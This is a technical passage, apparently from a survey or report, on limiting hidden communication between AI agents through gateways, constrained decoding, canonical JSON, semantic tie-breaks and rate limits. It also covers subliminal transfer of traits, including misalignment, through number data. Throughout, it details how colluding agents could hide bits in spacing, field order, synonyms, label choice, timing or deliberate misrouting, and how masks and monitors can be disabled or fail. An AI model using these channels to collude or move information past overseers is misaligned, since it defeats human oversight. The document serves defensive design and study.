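Suppose the privileged model needs an email address from an untrusted document. It calls a quarantined model, which has no tools, to find the address. Ordinary software called the orchestrator stores the answer and gives the privileged model only a label for it. The privileged model can issue a command to email that label, and the orchestrator fills in the real address when it sends the email. Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent uses this method to copy a meeting's description into the calendar.

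If the orchestrator assigns labels in a fixed order, a label carries no information about the content behind it. The privileged model receives at most 1 bit, which is whether an answer exists. But the content still reaches anyone who reads it later. If another agent reads the calendar, for example, it receives the meeting description as free text, and the designer has to count that text as a message to that agent.

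The privileged model can also signal by choosing among labels. If it may send a supplier any one of eight stored values, the choice carries up to 3 bits, in addition to whatever the value itself contains.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a simpler version for large collections of documents. To find this month's invoices, a separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no. A malicious file can at most get itself marked as an invoice. With 100 files, the answers carry up to 100 bits, but each model has seen only one file, so a secret in one file can affect only one answer. If one model read all 100 files, it could use every answer to signal a secret from a single file.

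### Where the agent protocols permit free text

Many designers will base their message format on an existing open standard, either the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, or Agent2Agent (A2A), which handles messages between agents. Both standards support structured data but don't require it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), dated 28 July, sets out MCP's current rules for tools. A tool can return text, images, audio, links or embedded files. It can also return structured data, for which its developer may supply a schema. If there is a schema, the server must follow it, and the client that receives the result is advised, but not required, to check the data against it.

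The July revision allows structured content to be any JSON value, including a bare string, according to the change log of the Model Context Protocol (2026). Previously it had to be an object with named fields. The specification's weather example has a "conditions" field that accepts any string, and the example's schema doesn't forbid extra fields.

A strict schema for the structured result still leaves several other places for text:

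- **The text copy.** For compatibility with older software, a tool that returns structured data should also return it as text. In one of the specification's examples, this "copy" is an English sentence.
- **Error messages.** Tools explain failures in free text, and clients should pass the explanation to the model so that it can try again.
- **Tool descriptions.** The server writes these in ordinary language for the model to read, and its list of tools can change over time.
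- **Requests for more input.** A server can reply with a question in free text and a string that the client sends back with its next attempt.
- **Handles.** A server can issue an identifier for something like a shopping basket, which the model repeats in later calls. For servers without user authentication, the specification suggests a random UUID, which has room for 122 bits.
- **Metadata.** Every request now carries a metadata field, and content can carry annotations such as a priority or the time of the last change.

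The specification limits an integer to a range that allows about 54 bits only if the client copies the value into a network header.

A2A, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, is at least as open. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project, describes A2A messages as made up of parts. A part can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, and according to Instaclustr it can also include a filename and arbitrary metadata. This openness is deliberate, since the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists support for many kinds of content among its principles.

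A designer can still use either protocol if the gateway applies its own stricter format. Having the gateway write a new message is safer than having it clean up the one it received. For the supplier report, the gateway would read the four values, check them against the schema, write a new message from them and discard the rest, including any text copy and metadata. It would also replace handles with numbers it assigns, and show the model only tool descriptions that a person has reviewed.

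Error messages would become a short list of codes, each counting as one more permitted message. Six codes would raise D from 5,280 to 5,286, and the limit would still be 12.4 bits.

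## Enforcing a grammar and a single written form

A schema restricts an agent only if software enforces it. While the model is writing, software on the sender's side can block every token that would break the format. The gateway can check the finished message and rewrite it in canonical form. Blocking tokens keeps honest agents' messages from being rejected, but only the gateway can protect against a dishonest agent.

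### How a grammar controls the next token

At each step, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which a sampler uses to draw the next token. Constrained decoding, as *XGrammar* (2024) describes it, limits which tokens are available at each step.

Suppose a report begins with an outcome field that must be either "passed" or "failed". The process runs as follows:

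1. The software keeps a record of how far the message has got in the grammar, known as the parser state. At this point, the state is "start of the outcome value".
2. The model scores every token.
3. The software works out which tokens may come next. A token qualifies if there is still at least one way to finish the message correctly. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, write this set as c(x) = {v ∈ V : xvy ∈ L for some y}, where x is the text so far, V the vocabulary, y any continuation and L the set of valid messages.
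4. The software adds 0 to the scores of those tokens and minus infinity to all the others. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives this formula for the mask. After softmax, the forbidden tokens have a probability of zero. The others keep their relative sizes but now add up to 1.
5. The sampler draws a token, the software updates the parser state, and the cycle repeats. Under the definition in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), the model may end the message only when the text so far is complete and valid.

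To keep the numbers small, imagine a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token | Probability before the mask | Permitted | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken | 0.4 | no | 0 |
| failed | 0.3 | yes | 0.75 |
| fine | 0.2 | no | 0 |
| passed | 0.1 | yes | 0.25 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.4, so the software divides each by 0.4. Entropy falls from 1.85 bits to 0.81.

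The figure of 0.81 bits applies to an agent that isn't trying to signal. A model's probabilities depend on everything it has read, including any secret. A dishonest agent can therefore send up to a full bit by putting nearly all the probability on "passed" to mean yes or on "failed" to mean no. The mask doesn't control that choice, so a reviewer should count the options and ignore their probabilities.

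Masking can even raise the entropy of honest traffic. If a model assigns probability 0.9 to a forbidden token and 0.05 to each of two permitted ones, the mask raises the entropy of the choice from 0.57 bits to 1 bit, because the two remaining tokens are equally likely.

The mask also changes how often whole messages appear, a point that *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) takes from earlier work on grammar-aligned decoding. Suppose a grammar accepts only the messages A1 and B1. Without the mask, the model is equally likely to start with A or B, but it writes 1 after A only 10% of the time and after B 90% of the time, so B1 appears nine times as often as A1. With the mask, 1 is the only permitted second token, so the two messages appear equally often. A monitor that compares traffic with a normal baseline therefore needs one recorded with the mask on.

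Speed is rarely a reason to leave out the mask. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3's about 262,000, and simple software checks every token against the grammar at each step. Li and colleagues do most of these checks in advance, which takes between half a minute and a minute for a typical JSON schema. With Llama 3, their software then needed 2.3 microseconds per mask, compared with 73 microseconds for the fastest existing tool. The mask's effect on accuracy is less settled. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured small gains in *JSONSchemaBench*, while *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that rigid schemas can make small models less accurate.

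A valid message can still be wrong. In function-calling tests described in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), the constrained model always produced valid calls but sometimes filled in the wrong value, such as a location that didn't match the expected "Mariposa, CA". A token-level grammar can't prevent such errors because it leaves the model several valid options, including wrong ones, and a dishonest agent has the same options.

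### Counting the messages a grammar permits

When a format has a fixed list of fields, as the supplier report does, a reviewer can count the possible messages by multiplying the number of options for each field. If a grammar lets parts of a message repeat, the reviewer needs a different method.

A regular grammar is one that software can check by moving between a fixed number of states, with no other memory. Take the earlier rule that a string of binary digits may not contain two 1s in a row. The software needs only two states. In the "free" state, the last digit was 0 or the string is still empty, so either digit may follow. In the "after 1" state, only a 0 may follow. The transition matrix lists how many symbols lead from each state to each other state:

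| From | To free | To after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 1 |
| After 1 | 1 | 0 |

Raising this matrix to the power n counts the routes of n steps, and each route corresponds to one permitted string. As strings get longer, each extra digit multiplies the number of permitted strings by a factor that approaches λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Here λ² = λ + 1, so λ is about 1.618. The capacity is log₂ λ, or 0.694 bits per digit. Shannon's figure for telegraphy comes from a similar calculation, adjusted for signals of different lengths.

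| Length | Permitted strings | Bits in total | Bits per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 3.0 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 144 | 7.2 | 0.717 |
| 100 | about 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 69.7 | 0.697 |

The long-run rate given by the eigenvalue slightly underestimates what a short message can carry in this case. Four digits at 0.694 bits each would carry 2.8 bits, but the true limit is 3. For messages with a maximum length, a reviewer should use the exact count of permitted strings. If the length can vary, the count has to include strings of every permitted length, because the sender can also signal by choosing when to stop.

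Averaging the choices at each step is less reliable. A sender that picks 0 and 1 equally often when it is free to choose has a free choice at two thirds of its steps, so it transmits 0.667 bits per digit. If it picks 0 in about 62% of its free choices, it is free to choose more often and transmits the full 0.694 bits per digit. An auditor who assumed even choices would miss this difference, which is small here but can be larger in other grammars.

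The matrix must also count each string exactly once. If the grammar can produce the same string by two routes, the reviewer has to convert the grammar to a form with one route per string and remove any state from which no valid message can be finished. Different ways of splitting a string into tokens also count as one if the receiver gets only the text. For example, a model can write "payments" as one token or as several shorter ones, but the receiver can't tell which. If the agents exchange token numbers instead of text, each way of splitting a word must be counted separately.

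### Nested structures and restricted English

A regular grammar can describe fixed fields, lists, and structures nested to a known depth. Brackets that can nest to any depth need a context-free grammar instead, because checking that each one closes requires keeping track of all those still open. A parser does this with a stack.

That extra freedom adds capacity. Consider 20 round brackets that must all match:

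| Rule | Permitted strings | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No nesting | 1 | 0 bits |
| At most two levels deep | 512 | 9 bits |
| Any depth | 16,796 | 14.0 bits |
| No matching required | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |

A string of 100 brackets nested to any depth can carry 90.7 bits out of a possible 100, so requiring the brackets to match removes very little capacity. Most reports between agents have a known depth, so a designer can set that depth as a limit and use a regular grammar.

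Agents that exchange program code need context-free grammars, and Li and colleagues test theirs on Java, Go and SQL. But programming languages let the writer invent variable names. Unless the gateway replaces them with standard names, they can carry hidden information much as free text can, even in a program that satisfies the grammar.

A controlled natural language is a restricted version of a human language, with a limited vocabulary and set rules for building sentences. The aerospace industry uses one called Simplified Technical English for maintenance manuals. Its dictionary has about 900 general words, and writers must use "start" instead of "begin" or "commence". An instruction can have at most 20 words. Such messages are easy for people to read when they review a transcript. But a free choice among 900 words carries 9.8 bits, so a 20-word sentence could carry up to about 196 bits.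 Grammar rules lower this figure by an amount that is hard to calculate, and the technical names writers may add raise it.

Some controlled languages, such as Attempto Controlled English from the University of Zurich, are precise enough for a computer to translate into logic. Attempto still allows both "Every customer has a card" and "If there is a customer then the customer has a card", which mean the same thing. A sender can hide up to one bit in each choice between two such sentences.

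A safer approach is for the agent to send only fields, which trusted software turns into a sentence such as "Two tests failed in the payments module." The sentence then carries no more information than the fields. Tailor takes this approach, using fixed rules to generate the message text from a restricted set of values.

| Format | What it can express | How to count it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
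| Regular grammar | Fields, lists, nesting to a fixed depth | Exact count, or the largest eigenvalue | The choice of values |
| Context-free grammar | Nesting to any depth, program code | Exact count for each length | Values, structure and invented names |
| Controlled natural language | Readable sentences on many subjects | Often only an upper limit | Values, wording and sentence structure |

### One way to write each message

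Besides choosing the order of fields, a JSON writer can replace any letter in a string with a numeric code. Each of the eight letters in "payments" can appear plain or as a code, so there are at least 256 ways to write the word. The way the module's name is written can therefore carry at least 8 bits, in addition to the 3 bits carried by the choice of module. JSON also allows any number of spaces between elements, so spacing can carry an unlimited amount of hidden data unless the gateway caps the length of the message.

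The remedy is to define one canonical form and deliver messages only in that form. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON. They wrote it for digital signatures, which fail if even one space changes between signing and checking. Its rules remove the spaces between elements, sort fields by name, specify which characters appear as codes, and give each number one notation, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002.

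These rules suit signatures, where two documents with different content should stay different. A gateway that wants to remove hidden signals has to go further:

| What can vary | Effect of RFC 8785 | What the designer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing between elements | Removes it | Nothing |
| Order of fields | Sorts them | Nothing |
| Repeated field names | Forbids them | Nothing |
| Numbers | Sets one notation | Limits on range and precision |
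| Order of items in a list | None | Sorting, wherever the order has no meaning |
| Characters that look alike | None | A list of permitted characters |
| Numbers and dates stored as text | None | One fixed pattern for each |
| Names for the same action | None | One permitted name per action |

The order of a list with five different items can carry 6.9 bits. Rundgren and colleagues give an example of numbers stored as text, where their rules treat "055" and "55" as different even though a program may read both as 55.

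Characters are harder to handle because Unicode contains so many. The same "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Unicode normalisation converts both to the same form, but RFC 8785 doesn't apply it. Normalisation also doesn't merge a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical. The simplest rule for short fields is to accept only basic Latin letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

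Someone who knows the task has to decide whether two action names mean the same thing. In Tailor's example, an assistant can write either "report" or "notify" in the same field. If both words start the same action, the gateway can allow one and reject the other. If they start different actions, the choice between them is part of the message's content, and merging them would change what the message does.

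*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* reports tests of such a canonicaliser, with 20 trials for each type of signal. The canonicaliser removed all measurable information from invisible characters, look-alike letters and the order of fields. But in the monitor's default settings, signals in spacing and in the choice of synonyms got through in full, because the parts of the software that handle them only logged them. With every part set to act, those signals disappeared too. The monitor's developer also built the test signals, so the tests can't rule out variations he didn't think of.

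Network security has used the same approach since around 2000. Intrusion-detection systems watch traffic for attacks, but different computers can reassemble overlapping pieces of data differently. An attacker could exploit this so that the monitor reconstructed a harmless message while the target received a harmful one. Engineers responded with normalisers, devices that rewrite traffic in transit so that every computer interprets it the same way. Researchers then used normalisers against hidden channels, for example by clearing parts of a packet's header that the connection didn't need.

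JSON has a similar problem. If a message contains two fields called "outcome", one program may read the first and another the second. The gateway could then approve "failed" while the receiver acts on "passed".

### The order of work at the gateway

The gateway can avoid these ambiguities by handling every message in the same order:

1. **Parse.** Read the message into separate values. Stop if a field name appears twice or if anything follows the end of the message.
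2. **Validate.** Check every value against the schema, including its range, precision and permitted characters.
3. **Canonicalise.** Write a new message from the values, using none of the original text.
4. **Deliver.** Send exactly that new message to the receiver.

If any step fails, the gateway delivers nothing. Rundgren and colleagues similarly require a program handling signed data to stop if parsing, checking the content or verifying the signature fails.

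Tailor's verifier and the egress monitor both canonicalise before they validate, so that later checks handle only one form. The order matters when canonicalising changes a value. If a sender writes "payments" with a Cyrillic "a", a gateway that validates first will reject the message because that word isn't on its list, while one that canonicalises first may replace the letter and accept the message. The receiver learns nothing from the letter either way, but validating first keeps the software from repairing a message that ought to fail. Any text field that the gateway normalises needs another check afterwards, because normalising can change its length. One common form of Unicode normalisation expands a single Arabic character into 18.

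Spacing and field order are different, since legitimate software varies in both. If a message deviates only in these ways, the gateway should rewrite it in the standard form and deliver it. If the gateway rejected such messages, a sender could add an extra space to get a message blocked and use its absence as a signal. The gateway can still log the original for investigators.

### Mistakes that undo the checks

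The mask alone does not reliably enforce the grammar. An agent that controls its own software can turn the mask off, and one that can run code may be able to write a message without it. Tailor treats the software that generates or later edits messages as untrusted.

The mask can also fail without an attack. Geng and colleagues tested four open-source tools on the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which has 45 categories of test cases. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid message in 38 categories, Outlines in 8, Llamacpp in 7 and Guidance in 1. The low figures for Outlines and Llamacpp are partly misleading, because these tools failed to process at least one schema in most categories. The tests date from early 2025, and newer versions may do better.

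Some gaps in enforcement are deliberate. Li and colleagues' tool, SynCode, saves time by checking only the first two grammar units in each token, which lets some invalid tokens through. They also couldn't convert five of the 100 JSON schemas in their tests into a grammar, so for those five they enforced only the general rules of JSON. They reported this, but a similar fallback in a working system could leave a message almost unrestricted without anyone noticing. A mask also can't guarantee a complete message. If the model reaches its output limit halfway through, the result is invalid even if every token was permitted.

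The mask is still useful because it makes accidental errors rare. A designer can then treat repeated rejections as a warning and suspend the agent, which would be impractical if ordinary agents often sent invalid messages.

Another mistake is to check the canonical form but deliver the original. Digital signatures normally work this way. The receiver's software canonicalises a copy of the message, checks the signature against it, and then uses the message as it arrived. Rundgren and colleagues count keeping the data in its original form as an advantage, but it means the original spacing and field order still reach the receiving agent, even though the signature is valid.

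Changes after validation cause similar trouble. Translating approved messages, removing personal details from them or reformatting them for display can bring back choices that the gateway had removed, especially if a language model does the rewriting. Tailor calls any such change a high-severity design defect unless the new version goes through the checks again, even when measured leakage looks acceptable. He applies this to human reviewers' edits too, and requires the system to record them as separate events with their own schema. His protocol also links each message to the previous one with a digital fingerprint, so that the verifier can detect a later change and reject the next message.

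Finally, the gateway has to block messages when its own software fails. Many systems ignore errors in add-on programs so that a single bug can't halt all traffic, but this means a check that crashes would let the message through. The egress monitor catches these errors and cancels the message if the failed check was one it enforces. The exception is an optional stage that uses a language model to rephrase each message. If that model is unavailable, the message continues without being rephrased, so an attacker who could overload the model could disable this stage.

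## Choices of content that a fixed format leaves open

Even if the grammar has no gaps and the gateway delivers every message in canonical form, the sender can still choose what to say wherever the gateway would accept more than one answer, as with the test agent's next step. If the gateway would accept M different contents, this semantic choice can carry up to log₂ M bits.

### Why M acceptable contents can carry log₂ M bits

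The derivation for a gateway with a fixed list applies here too, except that M counts only the messages that would pass as true. For a secret S, the facts A that the sender is supposed to report, and the delivered content Z, it gives

I(S; Z | A) ≤ H(Z | A) ≤ log₂ M

Colluding agents can reach this limit. Suppose the secret has M equally likely values, unrelated to the facts, and the receiver always identifies it from the message's content. The receiver's uncertainty about the secret then falls from log₂ M bits to zero, so the message carries exactly log₂ M bits about it.

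In his 2026 paper, Tailor calls this result a "semantic lower bound" and says that the leakage is at least log₂ M bits when agents make negligible errors. That wording is slightly off, because a choice among M contents can't carry more than log₂ M bits. The leakage equals log₂ M when the receiver makes no errors and is a little lower when it makes a few. With 15 contents and a 1% error rate, Fano's inequality guarantees at least 3.79 bits, compared with 3.91 for log₂ 15.

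The correction doesn't affect Tailor's practical conclusion that a narrow format can't remove leakage while the sender can still choose between valid contents. But the result describes what colluding agents could send, and an honest agent whose choices don't depend on the secret leaks nothing, no matter how large M is.

A sender can pass hidden information even when every message is vetted in advance. In September 2026, Dineen, Ren and colleagues reported in *Despite Instructions* that a receiver could recover a private value although the sender could only choose from a menu of faithful, pre-written summaries.

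### Fifteen acceptable reports on one offer

The supplier report described earlier has 5,280 possible messages, or 12.4 bits. Suppose the gateway can also compare each report with the supplier's offer. It can check the supplier's name and the stock exactly, but the rating is subjective, and the offer gives the delivery time only as "about eleven days". The gateway therefore estimates both, and accepts ratings within 1 point and delivery times within 2 days of its estimates.

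If the checker estimates a rating of 5 and a delivery time of 11 days, it will accept three ratings (4 to 6) and five delivery times (9 to 13). The sender can therefore choose among 3 × 5 = 15 acceptable reports, and that choice can carry log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. Checking the facts removes about two thirds of the original capacity, but the sender could still leak a 128-bit encryption key in 33 such reports.

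Fewer reports pass at the ends of the scales. With a rating of 0 and delivery in one day, only six pass, which allows 2.6 bits. These figures are upper limits, because a receiver that hasn't seen the offer may be unable to tell a deliberate choice from a difference in the facts.

**Coarser values.** Suppose the schema uses the coarser categories described earlier, where ratings of 0 to 3 are poor, 4 to 6 are fair and 7 to 10 are good. For the offer above, all the acceptable ratings are "fair" and all the acceptable delivery times are "up to two weeks". Only one report can pass, so the choice of report can't carry any hidden information.

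An offer with a rating of 7 and delivery in 8 days is near two category boundaries. Ratings within 1 point of 7 can be fair or good, and delivery times within 2 days of 8 can be up to one week or up to two. Four different reports therefore pass the check, and the choice among them carries 2 bits. Only four of the 11 ratings and eight of the 30 delivery times are close enough to a boundary to allow a choice. If all values are equally likely, coarser categories reduce the average from 3.7 bits to 0.6.

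Moving the boundaries can't remove the problem, because the values on either side of any boundary differ by only one step, so each is within the tolerance of the other. Wider categories make these cases rarer, but only using a single category would eliminate them, and that amounts to dropping the field.

**Recomputation.** A trusted component can compute a value from the offer and discard the sender's version, much as Lampson's customer computes the bill from a price list. If the gateway copies the delivery time from the offer, the sender can choose only among the three ratings, which leaves 1.6 bits. If the gateway also calculates the rating with a published formula, only one report is possible.

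This works near a boundary only if the gateway calculates the category from the offer itself. If it only converts the sender's number into a category, a sender that may write either 6 or 7 can still convey 1 bit by choosing between "fair" and "good". The same can happen if the formula includes a score the sender supplies.

The gateway can also break ties itself by listing all 15 acceptable reports and picking one. If neither the list nor the pick depends on the sender, the content carries no information about the secret, even near a boundary. A fixed rule, such as always taking the lowest acceptable rating, is easy to check but makes every supplier look worse. A random pick avoids that bias but makes individual reports less precise.

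The gateway has to list the alternatives without the sender's help. If the sender proposed them, it could propose just one, and the rule would have to select it. If the gateway applies its tolerances to the sender's figures instead of its own estimates, the sender can shift the whole list.

| What the gateway does | Offer rated 5, delivery in 11 days | Offer rated 7, delivery in 8 days |
|---|---|---|
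| Checks the tolerances only | 15 reports, 3.9 bits | 15 reports, 3.9 bits |
| Uses coarse categories | 1 report, 0 bits | 4 reports, 2 bits |
| Recomputes the delivery time | 3 reports, 1.6 bits | 3 reports, 1.6 bits |
| Uses coarse categories and recomputes the delivery time | 1 report, 0 bits | 2 reports, 1 bit |
| Recomputes both values | 1 report, 0 bits | 1 report, 0 bits |
| Applies a tie-break rule to its own list | 1 report, 0 bits | 1 report, 0 bits |

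These figures cover only the content of a report and leave out what an agent could signal by staying silent.

### When the task has a known answer

Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, analysed a task in which a trusted component can rewrite every message. One agent reads an incident record and tells a second agent which of 16 routes the incident should take. The trusted component reads the route from the message and delivers only the standard message for that route, so the second agent makes the same decisions as it would from the original message.

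A free choice among 16 routes could carry 4 bits, but each incident has only one correct route, so a sender can signal only by misrouting some incidents. Pandey and colleagues prove that if the secret is a yes-or-no fact with even odds whatever the correct route is, the leak per message, in bits, is at most twice the fraction of incidents misrouted. This limit holds with or without a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. In their test, which used a small language model and artificial records, 1.4% of incidents were misrouted, so the limit was 0.028 bits per message.

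The limit is only as reliable as the measured error rate. If a tenth of the incidents were misrouted, the limit would rise to 0.2 bits, and only someone who knows the correct routes could notice the errors.

Pandey and colleagues also show why traffic statistics can't replace this kind of rewriting. Even if a monitor confirms that an agent sends each message exactly as often as an honest agent would for each correct route, the monitor can't determine how much private information the messages carry unless the correct route already determines either the message or everything else in the record. Rewriting meets the first condition for a sender that routes correctly, because it leaves only one possible message for each route.

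### The clauses of Tailor's protocol

Tailor's protocol, which he calls CLBC, combines several of these measures in one test that every message must pass. The sender starts from the permitted task information A and a public random value R. It reduces them to a small structured object Z, which Tailor calls the latent, and fixed rules turn Z into the message text. A verifier then puts the whole envelope into standard form and checks six clauses in order:

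1. **Policy.** The envelope must contain a digital fingerprint of the rules currently in force, so that nobody can quietly substitute looser ones.
2. **Public randomness.** The random value for tie-breaks must follow a schedule fixed in advance. It could come from a beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at set times, combined with the record so far. Without this clause, a sender could keep drawing until it got the result it wanted.
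3. **Chained record.** The envelope must contain the fingerprint of the record up to that point.
4. **Schema.** Z may contain only the permitted fields and values.
5. **Canonical fields.** Metadata, the precision of numbers, tool calls and actions on the surrounding system must all be in their standard form.
6. **Proof.** A cryptographic proof, or a statement signed by secure hardware, must show that the sender followed the required steps from the stated input to the finished message.

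The verifier stops at the first failure and returns a code for the clause that failed. The receiving agent should not see this code or any other rejection code. The verifier runs its checks quickly, but the sender takes about half a minute per message to produce a full proof.

How far the protocol removes semantic choice depends on what the proof covers. Tailor defines Z as a fixed function of A and R. If that holds, Z can't vary with the secret, and the sender has no choice of content. Proving it is realistic for a delivery time that simple software copies from an offer. It is harder for a rating that depends on a language model's judgement, because the proof would have to cover the model's computation and all of its input. A proof that showed only that Z fits the schema and that the text follows from Z would still let the sender choose any of the 15 supplier reports.

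The input needs checking as well. A proof that the agent correctly processed an offer doesn't show that the supplier made that offer.

### The upper bound and its residual term

Tailor also derives a limit on what all the admitted messages together can reveal. Let T be the record of these messages, and let Zₜ be the structured object behind message number t. The variable Uₜ stands for anything else that can influence the message, such as when the agent sends it. The proof has four steps:

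1. The total leakage is the sum of what each message adds to the messages before it.
2. Once A and R are known, each message depends only on Zₜ and Uₜ, so it can't reveal more than those two reveal together.
3. Their joint leakage is the leakage through Zₜ plus whatever Uₜ adds.
4. By assumption, Uₜ adds at most Lₜ bits.

The result is

I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σₜ I(S; Zₜ | A, R, earlier messages) + Σₜ Lₜ

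Tailor splits the residual term, Lₜ, into four parts: timing, tool calls, the choice of tokens, and actions on the surrounding system. His theorem gives no way to calculate them, so the designer has to find a valid limit for each. If the designer overlooks a route or sets its limit too low, the total may be too low. The theorem also assumes that no message can bypass the verifier. It covers only admitted messages, so the designer has to count separately anything the receiver could learn from a rejection or from silence.

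Suppose the supplier agent sends 24 reports a day, each with 15 acceptable contents and a choice of two delivery slots. Each report can carry up to 3.9 bits in its content and 1 bit in its timing, for a total of about 118 bits a day. If the gateway recomputes both values, only the 24 bits from timing remain.

A second theorem shows that the designer can add up the limits for individual messages in this way even if the agents adapt to earlier messages, provided the limit for each message already accounts for everything sent before it.

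### Deciding which contents are equivalent

Someone has to decide which contents are equally good before a tie-break rule can be applied. This is usually feasible for a status report, because a log determines the correct values for most of the fields.

Plans are much harder to put into a standard order because some steps depend on others. Suppose an agent proposes a six-step change to the payments system. It must back up the database, alter the payments table and run the tests, in that order. It must also update the manual, tell the support desk and order a spare disk, but it can do these at any point. There are 120 acceptable orders, so the choice of order can carry 6.9 bits. A gateway that knows which steps depend on others can remove this choice by putting every plan into one standard order.

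But the list of dependencies has to be right. If it omits the rule that the backup comes first, the gateway may move the backup to the end and make a safe plan dangerous. An unnecessary rule will make the gateway reject good plans. Order is only one of the choices. Another agent might use a different backup tool, split the change into two stages or add a rehearsal. Whether those plans are equally good depends on cost, risk and the company's circumstances, and nobody can list all the alternatives in advance. For plans written as program code, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs do the same thing.

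*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (2026) studies hidden information when an opponent may alter the signal, much as a gateway might. The analysis assumes a public map of which signals share a meaning, and it limits how far the opponent may change that meaning. Someone designing a gateway for plans would first have to make such a map.

Tailor recommends tie-break rules or a larger allowance for leakage where many alternatives are valid. One version of his protocol estimates the number of alternatives and, if it exceeds a budget, either applies a tie-break rule or rejects the message. If the estimate is too low, too much hidden information would get through. In his experiments, decoders recovered hidden information far more often from planning and negotiation than from summaries, which fits the concern about having many valid alternatives. A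 designer can avoid much of this problem by having people write a few complete plans and letting trusted software choose among them, but this works only for tasks that people can foresee.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In the examples so far, a sender chooses a message for its effect on the receiver. Hidden information can also pass from one model to another unintentionally. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first reported that a model can pick up another model's behavioural traits by training on text that seems unrelated to those traits. The latest published version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* on 15 April.

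In the main experiment, the "teacher" was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano with an added instruction to love owls. The researchers asked it to continue sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 answers. The format allowed only 16 characters, consisting of digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and a filter removed the 23% to 38% of answers that broke it. The researchers used 10,000 of the remaining answers to train a "student", a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction.

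They then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 ways. It named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Students shifted towards their teacher's preference for all ten animals and trees in the experiment. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the added instruction showed no comparable shift.

The effect also occurred with more worrying traits. The researchers trained the larger GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They collected number sequences from this teacher and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control students. Code and written solutions to mathematics problems could also transmit traits.

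The filter controlled the form of the numbers, but the teacher still chose the numbers. Ten numbers from 0 to 999 can carry almost 100 bits, so 10,000 such answers can carry about a million bits.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, tested whether single-digit numbers would transmit a preference for an animal less strongly than three-digit ones, as they expected. In the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was instead stronger with single digits for every animal except the panda. This is consistent with the capacity limits, since 10,000 answers of ten single digits can still carry about 330,000 bits, far more than a preference for one animal requires. So reducing capacity may not weaken the effect while this much capacity remains.

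### Which models are affected

Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only when teacher and student started from the same base model or from closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o transmitted preferences to each other, probably because they share a starting point, but GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B did not do so reliably. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open-weight model.

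Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this pattern. Suppose a teacher and student start with identical parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The teacher takes one small training step towards some goal, and the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on data of any kind. The student also moves closer to the teacher's goal, unless the two steps happen to be at right angles. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiments, which used many steps and filtered data.

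Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed it in Qwen but found almost none in Ministral, a model from the company Mistral. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. In the open-weight models they tested, the effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

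The effect also depended on context. In one setup, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in 13% without it. However, OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training service, so these results can't show what happened in GPT-4.1. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which also used LoRA, found the effect in eight new tasks, although with summaries a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes didn't transfer at all. It also reports a method that prevents the transfer without harming task performance.

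GPT-4.1 nano did not acquire the preference when it just read the same examples in its prompt, so agents that only exchange messages are unlikely to pass on traits in this way. The risk arises when a developer later trains another model on the logs, even if every message passed the format checks of the gateway between the agents. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where models and training data come from. A developer could apply this by training on another agent's messages only when the two models have unrelated base models.

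A tie-break rule would also have prevented the transfer in the number experiment. Any sequence in the right format was acceptable, so trusted software could have replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, which would have contained no information about owls.

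## Setting limits on size, rate and total volume

Many tasks need an agent's judgement, so the designer can't always take away its choice of content, but the gateway can limit how many such choices the agent makes. There are four separate limits, and whichever one a dishonest sender would reach first is the one that protects a secret.

| Limit | Example | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a message | 300 characters | Free text, lists and attachments |
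| Messages per hour | 1 | Secrets that soon lose their value |
| Messages per task | 32 | Secrets that keep their value |
| Estimated hidden bits | 128 per task | Traffic that mixes tight and loose formats |

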